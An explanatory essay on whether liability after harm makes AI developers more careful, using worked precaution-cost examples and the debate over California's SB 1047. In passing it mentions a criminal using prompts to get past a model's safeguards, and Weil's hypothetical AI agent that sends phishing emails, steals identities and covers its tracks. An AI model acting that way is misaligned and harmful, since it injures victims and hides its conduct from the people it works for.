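# Can liability that applies only after harm make AI developers more careful?

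## What are liability after harm and rules before harm?

AI liability is a company's legal duty to pay for harm caused by an artificial intelligence system it builds or runs. Most of it is *ex post liability*, which arises only after harm has occurred. An *ex ante rule* requires a developer to do something before any harm occurs, such as pass a safety test, hold a licence or let in an auditor. A legislature can use either or both. How far it can rely on liability depends on whether the prospect of paying for harm makes developers more careful.

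### Tort law

Most private claims over AI harm fall under tort law, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. Torts include car accidents, assaults, medical malpractice and injuries from defective products, as the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. The victim, rather than the state, sues the person or company responsible, and if the claim succeeds, the court orders the defendant to pay damages.

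Usually the victim has to prove *negligence*, meaning that the harm resulted from the defendant's failure to take reasonable care. To decide what was reasonable in a 1947 American case, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the cost of the harm; if the precaution was cheaper, leaving it out was negligent. American courts also consider what others in the trade do, but following common practice doesn't always protect a defendant. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 case in which operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, even though tugboats commonly went without one at the time.

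After harm, a court examines only some of the choices that led to it. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people on the road. Weil expects the same for AI. Suppose a developer does all the standard testing before release, and a criminal then uses prompts to get past the model's safeguards and run a huge internet scam. On Weil's reading, the developer probably owes nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

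*Strict liability* is liability for harm the defendant caused, however careful the defendant was. Courts apply it to activities they regard as abnormally dangerous, and the stock examples are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Foom Liability*, explains the divide by familiarity: people know roughly what careful driving looks like, but they have a much harder time judging the proper level of care with a tiger. He puts the most extreme AI risks on the tiger's side. ("Foom" is his word for an AI system that improves itself very fast and slips out of its owners' control.)

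Weil wants courts to treat the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable current systems, as abnormally dangerous too. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes a prominent line of scholarship, going back at least to a 2014 article by Vladeck, that also favours a stricter standard than negligence for AI harm, either strict liability or product liability (a manufacturer's liability for defects). In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, from August 2026, the law professor Ryan Calo says that American courts are unlikely to adopt these stricter standards under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that a company was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system, and reasonable AI safety practice is not fully settled. Calo thinks negligence can still push companies towards better testing, as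 it has in computer security.

*Compensatory damages are* money to make up for the harm the claimant suffered. *Punitive damages* are added to compensation to punish or deter. Under American law, a jury may award them only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution's due process clause limits their ratio to the compensatory award, as Weil tells AXRP.

Some injurers escape paying, so economists have a reason unrelated to malice for wanting damages above the harm. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) shows that if an injurer pays in only a fraction *q* of the cases in which it does harm, multiplying damages by 1/*q* brings the expected payment back up to the full harm. A polluter who has to pay for only one spill in four, because no one can trace the others, should then pay four times the harm from that spill. Weil makes a similar proposal for AI, which would add punitive damages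 after a *near miss*, an event that caused limited harm but could have caused a catastrophe.

### Harm to strangers

Why should the law have to make anyone pay? For harm to a developer's own customers, it sometimes doesn't. If customers knew exactly how risky each product was, they would pay less for the risky ones, and, as Shavell points out, sellers would then have the right incentive to reduce risk without any liability at all. (Real customers know much less than that, which is one argument for product liability.)

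Suppose a company sells access to a model, and a customer's use of it helps to shut down a hospital that has dealt with neither of them. The hospital had no chance to bargain over the price, so the price didn't reflect its risk. Economists call this kind of cost a *negative externality*, and the textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the cost bear it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, considers this externality the core policy problem of frontier AI, because training and deploying these systems creates risks, some of them catastrophic, that the developers don't bear.

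A tax is another way to make developers pay for the harm they cause, and for some externalities it works better than liability. Weil compares AI with climate change. A ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, so a government can tax emissions by the ton, but a flood victim could hardly trace the flood to a particular emitter. He expects the reverse with AI. Two models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so there is no obvious unit to tax, but a person injured by a specific system has someone to sue.

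That last part won't hold for every harm. Weil concedes that tort law doesn't deal well with political disinformation, where no individual has a claim, or with a developer whose open release of a model leads rivals to rush out a careless one. The argument also leaves out the good that AI does for people who don't pay for it. If developers capture only part of the benefit of their work, charging them for all of the harm might leave society with too little AI. Weil proposes subsidising the beneficial work directly, because excusing every developer from part of its risk is a poorly targeted subsidy. This seems right in principle, though it assumes that the subsidies are paid and go to the right people.

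### Before, during and after

Tort damages and taxes are two of several legal tools, which can be arranged by when they apply. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies such tools by the type of sanction, when the law intervenes, and who enforces it. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) illustrates the stages of intervention with examples. A government can refuse to let a nuclear plant operate. It can fine a hotel that opens without sprinklers, even if there is no fire. Or it can wait until there is a fire and let the guests sue.

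Applied to AI, with taxes and audits added, the stages look like this:

| Stage | Tools | What triggers them | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the activity | Licence, tax | A plan to train or release a system | The state |
| During the activity, before harm | Audit, fine for breaking a safety rule, injunction (a court order to stop) | The developer's conduct | The state, or for an injunction usually a person under threat |
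| After harm | Compensatory and punitive damages | An injury | The victim |

The middle row includes what people in the AI debate call *pre-harm enforcement*, a power to sue or penalise a developer for an unsafe practice before it has hurt anyone. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, objected to it in a letter to California lawmakers about SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill on frontier AI. The company wanted the bill to focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement" (quoted in Weil) and to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes.

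Under liability after harm, the duty to pay arises only once harm has occurred, but the law creating that duty can already exist. A legislature can pass a strict liability statute years before anyone has a claim under it, and developers can read it in the meantime. Such a rule may well affect conduct before harm, but only through the developer's own forecast of what will happen later, whereas a licensing authority can refuse permission directly.

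Each stage also needs different knowledge. To set a tax at the expected harm, the state has to estimate how dangerous a system is before anything has gone wrong; under strict liability, a court has only to look at the harm in front of it. (Shavell's fuller comparison of liability with regulation also weighs the injurer's ability to pay and the cost of running each system.)

### The precaution model

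The standard economic account of how liability affects care is short. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets it out and credits the basic results to a 1973 paper by John Prather Brown. Let *x* be what a developer spends on precaution, *p(x)* the probability of harm given that spending, and *H* the damages it will owe if harm occurs. The developer chooses *x* to minimise

*x + p(x)H*

The first term is the cost of being careful, which the developer pays whether or not harm occurs. The second is *expected liability*, the probability of having to pay for harm multiplied by the amount payable. More precaution raises the first term and lowers the second, but each further dollar spent on precaution reduces risk by less than the one before. So the developer keeps spending until another dollar would cut expected liability by less than a dollar.

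The best level of precaution for society is the one that minimizes the sum of precaution costs and expected harm. If damages equal the harm, *H* is the same number in society's problem and the developer's, so a developer that cares only about its own costs picks that level.

A precaution is often a yes-or-no choice, and it is worth taking if it costs less than the expected liability it removes. Suppose a developer is about to release a system that has a 2% chance of causing $10bn of harm to third parties. An extra round of testing and repair would cost $40m and halve the chance, to 1%. The developer is strictly liable and expects to pay in full and immediately.

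| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution | $0 | $40m |
| Chance of harm | 2% | 1% |
| Expected liability | $200m | $100m |
| Total expected cost | $200m | $140m |

The precaution costs $40m and cuts the developer's expected liability by $100m. The developer is $60m better off with it, and so takes it even if no regulator knows that the precaution exists.

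Negligence leads to the same choice here for a different reason. The precaution costs less than the expected harm it prevents, so under Judge Hand's test a developer that skips it is negligent and faces the full $200m of expected liability. A developer that takes it spends $40m and owes nothing, even if the harm happens anyway. This illustrates Shavell's general result that both rules produce the same precaution as long as the court sets the standard of care at the right level and can see what the developer did.

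Strict liability and negligence lead to different decisions about whether to release the system at all. Even with the $40m precaution, $100m of expected harm remains, which the developer bears under strict liability and strangers bear under negligence. Suppose the release would earn the developer $100m before any of these costs and benefit nobody else. Under negligence, the developer spends $40m on the precaution, keeps $60m and releases the system, although the release leaves the world $40m worse off in expectation. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose that $40m, so it doesn't release the system. Shavell explains that courts judge how carefully people do something, but rarely how much of it they do. He notes that research and development is also hard to write into a standard of care. This matters for AI because Weil argues for strict liability partly on the grounds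 that negligence rewards developers for following known safety practices and gives them no reason to look for better ones.

"In full and at once" depends on several assumptions, and if any of them is wrong, the $100m saving changes but the $40m does not. The developer must know the two probabilities and weigh a small chance of a huge loss at its average value. Someone must trace the harm to the developer, sue within any *statute of repose*, and win. Such a statute bars claims once a fixed period has passed since a product was sold or an act was done. The developer must not be *judgment-proof*, that is, unable to pay the damages a court would award. The bill must also arrive soon enough, and fall enough on the developer rather than on an insurer, to affect the decision.

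Two views of ex post liability draw different conclusions from this arithmetic.

The *low-cost argument* is that liability limited to serious harm costs little if such harm is unlikely. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could then still agree on the rule. Hanson similarly looks for policies that bring big benefits if the risk is high and low costs if the risk is low.

The *expectations view* holds that liability changes developers' behaviour only through what they expect to pay later. Weil likewise says that the expectation of liability, not the damages themselves, has to shape their decisions. A liability rule therefore gives a developer no reason to act differently if the developer expects to pay nothing under it.

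## Does a liability rule cost nothing if harm is unlikely?

The low-cost argument has three premises:

1. A developer pays under the rule only if its system causes serious harm.
2. If serious harm is unlikely, the developer should expect to pay little.
3. What developers expect to pay is what the rule costs.

A liability rule that applies only after harm costs little if serious harm is unlikely. If serious harm is likely, the rule costs more but also does more good.

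Robin Hanson comes close to making the whole argument in *Foom Liability*. He is less worried than some people about extreme AI disasters in the near term, but he doesn't want policy to depend on his or anyone else's estimate of the risk. As a compromise, he proposes strict liability with extra damages for the most alarming kinds of AI accident. People who agreed on that would only have to argue about the size of the extra damages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic about AI than Hanson, replied that he "could see it actually helping" if it were enforced worldwide. So the rule has some appeal on both sides, though worldwide enforcement is a very demanding condition. Hanson also claims only that the rule would have "low costs", not that it would have none.

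Supporters of California's SB 1047 gave a different reason to think its liability would cost little. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that after late amendments the bill's large fines applied only if harm had happened or was imminent, and that its main duty was to take reasonable care. The common law already imposes that duty, so a developer whose carelessness caused a catastrophe would face a lawsuit with or without the bill, and would probably lose. Senator Wiener likewise told Lawfare that people can already sue AI developers.

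Hanson's rule would be cheap because the harm is rare, whereas this one would be cheap because developers already owe the duty. But a duty they already owe can't add much deterrence either. Mowshowitz more or less accepts this, since he thinks the bill would mainly add transparency to existing law. Developers would also have faced some of the bill's costs whether or not anyone was harmed. Those covered would have had to write a safety plan, publish test results and pay for a yearly audit, and an audit costs about the same whether the chance of disaster is 2% or 0.02%. Mowshowitz presumes that a company spending $100m on training can afford one. He may be right, but the argument that liability is cheap doesn't apply to these requirements.

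### The low-risk case

The developer in the previous section could halve a 2% chance of $10bn of harm with a $40m round of extra testing. Suppose the chance is 0.02% instead, and the developer knows this. The testing would then cut the chance to 0.01%, reducing expected liability from $2m to $1m. The developer would skip the testing because it would be spending $40m to save $1m.

That is also the right decision for everyone else, because the testing would prevent only $1m of expected harm. The testing becomes worth its $40m cost once the chance of harm without it reaches 0.8%, because halving a 0.8% chance of $10bn in harm prevents $40m of expected harm.

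A legislature that doesn't know the true risk could also require the testing. The table shows the world's gain or loss under each policy, compared with a developer that never does the testing. It leaves out the cost of running the courts or the regulator.

| Policy | Chance of harm is 2% | Chance of harm is 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing | gains $60m | loses $39m |
| Strict liability | gains $60m | no change |

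Liability does at least as well as a fixed safety requirement in both columns, and the legislature doesn't have to know which column applies, though the developer does. This advantage is the correct part of the low-cost argument.

The third premise overstates the cost in one respect. If harm occurs, damages move the loss from the victims to the developer but don't increase it. So the $2m of expected liability is a cost to the developer but not an extra cost to society, because the victims would otherwise bear the same $2m of expected harm.

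Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that liability "scales automatically with risk". Safety regulation has up-front costs that grow as the rules get stricter, so legislators need some agreement about the danger before they can pass it. Because experts disagree so widely about AI, Weil expects the rules to be either too lax or too strict. Prior approval has a similar problem, since the regulator must decide which risks are acceptable while experts still disagree. He says liability doesn't require anyone to resolve that disagreement first.

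Weil adds that the risk becomes visible in cases where people are actually injured. This seems right for frequent harms, because a system that injures a hundred people leads to more claims than a system that injures one. But if one developer's system has a 2% chance of causing a rare catastrophe and another's has a 0.02% chance, most likely neither will cause one, and no lawsuit or award will show which system was riskier. The hundredfold difference in the developers' expected liability then appears only in their own forecasts.

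### What a developer pays when nothing goes wrong

The third premise also leaves things out. A developer that never causes serious harm may still pay for a liability rule in several ways:

- It hires lawyers and delays releases because it can't tell what the rule requires.
- It defends itself against lawsuits that have no merit.
- It loses a case over harm that someone else caused.
- It buys precautions that will look good in court but barely reduce the risk.
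- It pays more for capital, because investors worry about a huge verdict.
- It drops a useful product.

The low-cost argument depends mostly on whether these costs shrink as harm becomes less likely. Some do. A rule limited to serious harm should produce few baseless suits, because a claimant can sue only after a disaster. But the developer may not have caused that disaster. Large cyberattacks will happen however safe a particular model is, and the victims will look for a defendant with money.

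Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that someone else's $10bn disaster leads to a lawsuit against the low-risk developer, and that the court would wrongly blame the developer if it had skipped the extra testing. An accurate court wouldn't blame it, even under a negligence rule, because it isn't negligent to skip a $40m precaution that prevents $1m of harm. With the inaccurate court, skipping the testing has an expected cost of $50m, so the developer buys the testing and the world loses $39m, as if the testing had been compulsory. Under strict liability, the court wouldn't consider whether the developer had done the testing. If it made the same mistake about who caused the disaster, the developer would face the $50m expected cost whether or not it tested, and it might cancel a release that would earn less than that.

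The 0.5% figure is invented. Good estimates don't seem to exist for the real figure for AI, the number of baseless suits, or the effect on the cost of capital. Without them, nobody can say whether the costs on this list are trivial compared with the expected liability or many times larger.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from medicine. National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025), an article in favour of a moratorium on AI rules, cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo on companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. A surge in these suppliers' liability risk had a "large and negative" effect on innovation in implants. The parallel with AI is fairly close. A frontier developer also sells a general-purpose input to firms it barely knows, and a supplier that earns little from a risky group of customers can stop serving them. But we can't tell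 from a fall in innovation whether the missing implants would have done more good than harm. The suppliers were also presumably worried about injuries to patients, which are much more common than the disasters a rule for serious harm would cover.

The National Law Review article also describes work by Eric Helland and colleagues on how a producer's liability affects its distributor. Raising the producer's liability can make the distributor less careful if the two share the liability, and sales of a risky product may then go up. In AI, a company might similarly stop monitoring its chatbot closely because it expects the model's developer to pay for much of the damage.

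A liability rule can also stop the release of a useful product even when courts make no mistakes. Suppose a small developer wants to give a model away. It expects to make $1m from related consulting, users would gain $50m, and the model has the same 0.02% chance of causing $10bn of harm. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $2m in damages and lose $1m overall, so it doesn't release the model. Society loses $49m in expected net benefit because the developer would bear the full expected harm but receive only $1m of the $51m in benefits. A negligence rule would avoid this result if the developer took reasonable care.

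### The dispute over innovation

Many critics of AI liability worry about the burden it would place on developers. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, makes this case in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). He accepts that some lawsuits against AI companies are justified, and calls the one against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user "unquestionably warranted". But he objects that state bills rely on phrases such as "reasonable protections" and "unreasonable risk" when there is no agreement on what they mean, who should define them or which company in the supply chain must meet them. He expects that judges without technical training would end up deciding, and that the burden would fall hardest on small developers, which lack the compliance teams that large labs have. He also fears "accountability theatre", where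 companies produce paperwork but little safety.

Weil replied eight days later. He agrees with Frazier that governments know little about managing AI risk, but thinks this favours liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which know more. He also thinks Frazier exaggerates the problem of conflicting state laws, because the elements of negligence are much the same in every state and strict liability has no list of required precautions that could vary. Wherever strict liability applies, the developer has to make the system safe enough to justify the exposure to liability.

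This answers the worry about fifty different compliance manuals well, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. Frazier and Weil both discuss a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design. In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks, so that even a careful user would neither prevent nor notice it. Under current law, the victims might have to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken, and there may not be one. Under the bill, they could recover from the developer if a human who did the same would have committed a tort, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen the conduct. Judges would no longer have to say how a careful lab trains a model, which helps with Frazier's point about expertise.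 They would still have to decide what the user could have foreseen, and what it means for software to have the state of mind that some torts require. Weil says much less about the burden on small developers.

Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, calls the risk of inhibiting innovation the strongest argument against strict liability. He replies that if a system's social value exceeds its social cost, building it should still be profitable after the developer pays for the harm. In *The Case for AI Liability*, he adds that AI's promise is large enough to keep investment attractive. This argument is plausible for a company with billions in revenue. Without the kind of subsidy Weil proposes, it fails for the free model above, because the developer receives only a tiny share of the model's large social value.

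The policy writer Dean Ball, in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, fears that tort claims could bring software's growth "to a dramatic halt". He notes that innovative technologies very often have some protection from such claims, and lists the COVID vaccine, SpaceX launches, cell phone towers and social media. Software has had informal protection, because developers disclaim liability in their terms of service and courts have struggled to say what a careful programmer does.

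The list is only suggestive, because governments may grant shields to technologies they already value. It's also easy to write a list that points the other way. In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus observes in passing that people take liability for granted with cars, aeroplanes and medicine.

Most of the costs that worry Ball would come from liability for ordinary harm, which a rule for serious harm wouldn't cover. He doubts that such a limit would last because, in his view, the definitions that limit liability have gradually eroded over time. American judges and juries created most of strict product liability without any legislature voting for it. But if courts can do that, they can extend liability to AI whether or not a legislature first passes a narrow statute, and Ball himself considers defending the status quo the riskiest option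 for developers. Liability has also narrowed at least once. He reports that in 1998 an influential guide for judges moved design defects from strict liability back towards something like negligence.

Ball also doubts that liability does much to prevent catastrophes. He thinks managers tend to ignore such extreme losses instead of paying to prevent them. If so, a rule limited to serious harm might cost developers little mainly because they ignore it.

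The computer scientist Andrew Ng objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that a developer can't ensure that no customer will ever use its model to do enormous damage. Fortune (2024) reported that other opponents had a similar fear, that the bill's vague language could make developers liable for what customers did with their models. *Stop Losing on AI Liability* quotes Ng's comparison with electric motors, which go into blenders, dialysis machines and guided bombs. He argues that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful, so people would also lose harmless products like blenders.

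The economics don't quite support Ng's argument. If manufacturers sold 100 million motors a year and bombs containing them did $200m of harm, full liability would add $2 to the cost of each motor. Companies would still make blenders, though the first verdict might bankrupt a small motor manufacturer without insurance. Ng would be right if courts charged manufacturers for far more than the harm their motors did, or if the harm were large compared with the value of motors. In the second case, though, it's less clear that manufacturers should sell motors to anyone who asks.

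SB 1047 made developers liable only if they had failed to take the precautions it set out, as Weil complained at the time, so it also wasn't a rule of that kind. Brookings lists as false the claim that the bill would make developers "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Marcus replied to Ng that somebody has to bear the loss, and that Ng seemed happy for society to pay for even half a billion dollars of damage. He also complained that Ng never said which of the bill's requirements would stifle anyone.

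Developers who release their models openly have an answer to Marcus, though. A developer can monitor customers who use a model on its servers and cut them off, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. In a statement on Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation said that open-source developers would assume "indefinite liability" for any hostile retraining of their models. The final bill partly addressed this by passing responsibility to anyone who spent $10m or more on retraining, but a criminal could probably do a lot of damage for less. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted that start-ups would "just die" without open models, while Meta would be fine. Daniel Kokotajlo, a whistleblower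 from OpenAI, predicted that the stifling of progress would "fail to materialize". The bill narrowly failed to become law, so neither prediction was tested.

Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, argues that litigation risk discourages companies from adopting AI even where it would be fairer or more efficient than human judgement, and that large firms can absorb the cost more easily than start-ups and non-profits. But his main examples are Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and New York City's yearly bias audits for hiring software. Much of the cost of these rules comes from work that companies must do before anyone has complained of harm, so the examples are evidence about ex ante rules more than about liability. Lyons is content to hold companies responsible for AI harm under general law.

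### Should a safe developer object?

The low-cost argument can be used to accuse developers who object to liability of not believing their own products are safe, since a developer that really believed this would expect to pay almost nothing. Lovely makes a similar charge against the opponents of SB 1047. He writes that it's very hard to hold both that AI will matter as much as the industrial revolution and that it carries no risk of catastrophe.

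If courts make no mistakes and lawsuits cost nothing, a developer that thinks harm is unlikely usually has little reason to object to liability. Suppose it expects to earn $100m from a release and puts the chance of a $10bn disaster at 0.02%. Its expected liability is only $2m. It should arguably welcome the rule, because a careless rival with a 2% chance of the same disaster would expect to pay $200m. But the developer of a free model can honestly believe harm is unlikely and still object, because even $2m is more than it would earn from the release.

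There are more exceptions with realistic courts. A developer can be sure that its product is safe but much less sure that a jury will agree, or that the court will blame the right company. In the earlier example, this fear alone was worth $50m. Legal costs matter too. If preparing for the rule costs $10m, that is a tenth of what a large developer earns from a $100m release, but all of what a small one earns from a $10m release.

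Asking a developer which amendment would satisfy it would be more informative. A developer that fears paying for disasters other people caused should be content with a stricter test of causation. SB 1047 moved in that direction when an amendment changed "enabled" to "materially enabled", so that a model's minor contribution to a disaster wouldn't count. A profitable developer that still objects to paying for harm its own system caused presumably thinks such harm is reasonably likely. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reports OpenAI's support for such a limit, but that support doesn't show which of these concerns OpenAI has, because a limit on liability protects a company from both deserved and undeserved verdicts.

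The argument that a liability rule costs developers nothing if harm is unlikely also has a problem if liability works through developers' expectations. A developer confident enough not to worry about the rule won't become more careful because of it, even if that confidence is misplaced.

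## How can a liability rule change behaviour before anyone has been harmed?

A developer decides how much testing to do long before a court could order it to pay damages. On the expectations view, which Weil accepts, liability works only through what developers expect to pay. If that is right, a rule can change the testing decision even if no court ever issues a judgment under it.

Suppose strict liability persuades the developer in the running example to do the $40m of extra testing, which cuts the chance of a $10bn disaster from 2% to 1%. There is then a 99% chance that the disaster never happens and no victim ever sues, but the rule has still prevented $100m of expected harm. So a lack of court cases doesn't show that a liability rule is useless. (It doesn't show that the rule is working either, since there was a 98% chance of no disaster without the testing.)

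A liability rule can change developers' behaviour before anyone has been harmed only if they know the rule in advance, and courts are badly placed to tell them. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, a podcast interview, Weil explains that a court can't announce how it will treat AI. It has to wait for a case, decide it and publish its reasons, which make the next decision slightly easier to predict. That works well enough when a field moves slowly, but if AI moves fast, developers may make their most dangerous decisions before the first serious case reaches a verdict. Weil therefore wants legislatures to write the rule down early.

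A statute doesn't have to make every award predictable. Weil told AXRP that juries can be quite inaccurate as long as they don't consistently award too much or too little. Suppose half of all juries would award $5bn for the disaster and the other half $15bn. The average is still $10bn, so the testing saves the developer $100m in expected liability. But if every jury awarded damages equal to only a third of the harm, the testing would save $33m and the developer would skip it.

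### What the developer thinks the risk is

These calculations use the true chance of harm, but the developer has only its own estimate. Suppose it thinks the risk is a quarter of its true size, and so puts the chance of disaster at 0.5% without the testing and 0.25% with it. It then expects the testing to save it $25m (0.25% of $10bn). Since the testing costs $40m, the developer skips it, and the world misses out on a net gain of $60m. The developer would still owe the full $10bn if the disaster happened, but it thinks that is very unlikely.

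The same mistake can lead to a release that shouldn't happen. The first section described a release that would earn the developer $100m and benefit nobody else. Strict liability stops that release if the developer estimates the harm accurately. With the low estimate, the developer expects to pay only $50m in damages if it skips the testing, so it releases the untested system and expects to keep the other $50m. The true expected harm is $200m, so the release leaves the world $100m worse off on average.

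Let *b* be the developer's estimate of the risk as a fraction of the true risk. The developer does the testing only if

*b* × $100m > $40m

which means that *b* has to be more than 0.4. Some optimism is therefore harmless. A developer that puts the risk at 1% when it's really 2% still does the testing. Cheap precautions also survive more optimism than expensive ones. If the same reduction in risk cost only $5m, a developer that believed in just a tenth of the true risk would still pay for it. The precautions that optimistic developers drop first are the costly ones, such as delaying a release. That matters for Weil's proposal, because one of the things he hopes liability will do is persuade a lab to wait six months for better tools if it isn't confident that a system is safe.

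A developer can also estimate the danger correctly but misjudge how much testing would reduce it. If it accepts that the chance of disaster is 2% but thinks the testing would only lower it to 1.9%, it values the testing at $10m.

The expectations view weakens the low-cost argument because the fraction *b* reduces the developer's perceived cost of the rule and its incentive to be careful by the same proportion. The developer that thinks the risk is a quarter of its actual size expects liability of $50m instead of $200m, and it values the testing at $25m instead of $100m. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, gives a short version of the low-cost argument when he says that nobody has anything to worry about if the systems are safe. He's right, but how much a company worries depends on how safe it *thinks* its systems are.

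The conflict doesn't arise every time. Here are three cases, each with strict liability and the same $40m testing:

| Case | True chance of harm | Developer's estimate | Liability it expects without testing | Value it puts on testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is unlikely and the developer knows it | 0.02% | 0.02% | $2m | $1m | Skips the testing, rightly |
| Harm is likely and the developer knows it | 2% | 2% | $200m | $100m | Does the testing; the world gains $60m |
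| Harm is likely and the developer denies it | 2% | 0.02% | $2m | $1m | Skips the testing; the world misses the $60m gain |

("Likely" is relative here. A 2% chance of a $10bn disaster is high enough to justify the testing.)

The low-cost argument holds for the two developers that estimate their risk correctly. According to that argument, the rule may be expensive if the danger is real, but it would then be worth the money.

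A developer that denies a real danger expects the rule to cost it as little as it would cost a developer that really is safe, so the rule has just as little effect on its behaviour. The rule therefore doesn't deter the developer in the very case where, according to the low-cost argument, it was supposed to do some good. It can only compensate victims afterwards, if the developer can pay.

Until something goes wrong, an outsider can't easily tell a safe developer from one in denial about its risks, because both expect to pay $2m, skip the testing and worry little about the rule. A developer's lack of concern about liability therefore shows legislators what it believes, but not whether its product is safe.

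The low-cost argument works badly if the people who doubt the danger run the labs. It works better if the sceptics are mostly voters or legislators and the developers take the danger seriously, because it can then win the sceptics' support for a rule that changes what developers do. Hanson and Yudkowsky, neither of whom runs an AI company, can agree on a liability rule even though they disagree about the risk. If several developers estimate the same risk and some underestimate it, those with the lowest estimates will tend to test least and release first, so a reasonable average estimate across the industry offers little reassurance.

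### Misjudgement or indifference?

How much this matters depends on why developers take too much risk. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Weil how to tell whether developers understand the danger but don't bear the consequences, or misjudge the danger.

Weil's argument for liability fits the first possibility. He imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100bn and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The bet is good for the company, because its own loss would be tiny compared with everyone else's, but Weil reckons it is bad for the world. Such a company understands the odds, and making it bear more of the loss would change its decision.

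Filan pointed out that many people put the chance of catastrophe above 10%, at least for AI development as a whole if not for a single system. If the risk is that high, the people running an AI company have strong selfish reasons to stop even without liability, since they would lose everything too. If they carry on, it is most likely because they don't believe the estimate. Liability then adds little, because the damages they expect to pay depend on a probability they have already dismissed. Liability therefore seems best suited to risks small enough for a well-informed developer to take knowingly.

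Weil called it a fair critique that liability may not deter developers who doubt the risk. His example was Meta, where Yann LeCun didn't really believe in existential risk from AI and so wouldn't worry much about being liable for it. Weil's 2024 article replied to three critics, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who also worried about developers who would go ahead regardless. His answer both times was to make developers buy insurance, so that a more cautious company, the insurer, also has to accept the risk.

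He also thinks people can expect too much of policy here. If a system looked safe given everything anyone could have known, and then turned out not to be, he doubts that any policy short of a ban would have helped. This seems right for a danger nobody could have foreseen, but it's less convincing for a developer that ignored warnings its rivals took seriously, which is the more worrying kind of denial.

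Larger damages could offset a developer's optimism, much as Shavell's multiplier offsets the chance that an injurer escapes paying. If a court awarded $40bn for the $10bn disaster, the developer that thought the risk was a quarter of its actual size would again value the testing at $100m. But its better-informed rivals would face the same $40bn, and some would give up useful products because of it. The legislature would also need to know how optimistic each developer was. No multiple would affect a developer that thinks the chance of disaster is zero.

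### Whether the developer expects to pay

A developer that estimates the risk correctly may still doubt that it will have to pay. If it sees only a one-in-four chance of paying after a disaster, it again values the testing at $25m and refuses it. Doubts about the risk and doubts about having to pay multiply. Suppose a developer estimates the risk at 60% of its true level and sees a 60% chance of having to pay if the disaster happens. Either belief alone would leave the testing worth $60m to the developer, which is enough to justify it, but the two together reduce its value to $36m, and the developer refuses it.

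A clear statute can reduce doubts about what the law requires, but it doesn't change a developer's view of its own technology or guarantee that anyone will enforce the law later.

One obstacle is that victims rarely sue over a danger they can't find out about. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found good evidence of this in medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally publishes the reports it receives of injuries and malfunctions, and lawyers search them for possible cases. Between 1999 and 2019, however, the makers of about 100 types of device could send many of these reports in bulk to a second database that the FDA didn't disclose, and they sent 5.8 million. Only reports in the public database made lawsuits more likely. An AI developer that keeps its incidents secret can presumably expect fewer lawsuits too. If so, requiring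 developers to publish incidents would increase their expected liability without any change to liability law.

The developer also has to expect the rule to still apply when someone is harmed. American legislatures and courts have sometimes removed liability for products that were already in use. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which protected makers of small aircraft, including those already flying, from product liability claims once an aircraft was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, calculate that owners of about 65% of the aircraft already flying lost the right to sue the manufacturer as soon as the Act passed. A company that had spent extra on safety in 1970 because it expected to be liable for decades had overestimated its liability.

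In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally couldn't bring state-law claims over the design of devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Galasso and Luo report that lawsuits over such devices then fell compared with those over other high-risk devices. Weil worries that judges might similarly decide that a new AI safety regulation replaces tort law. He wants any such regulation to include a savings clause stating that existing liability remains in place. The clause would make such a ruling less likely, but a later legislature could repeal it.

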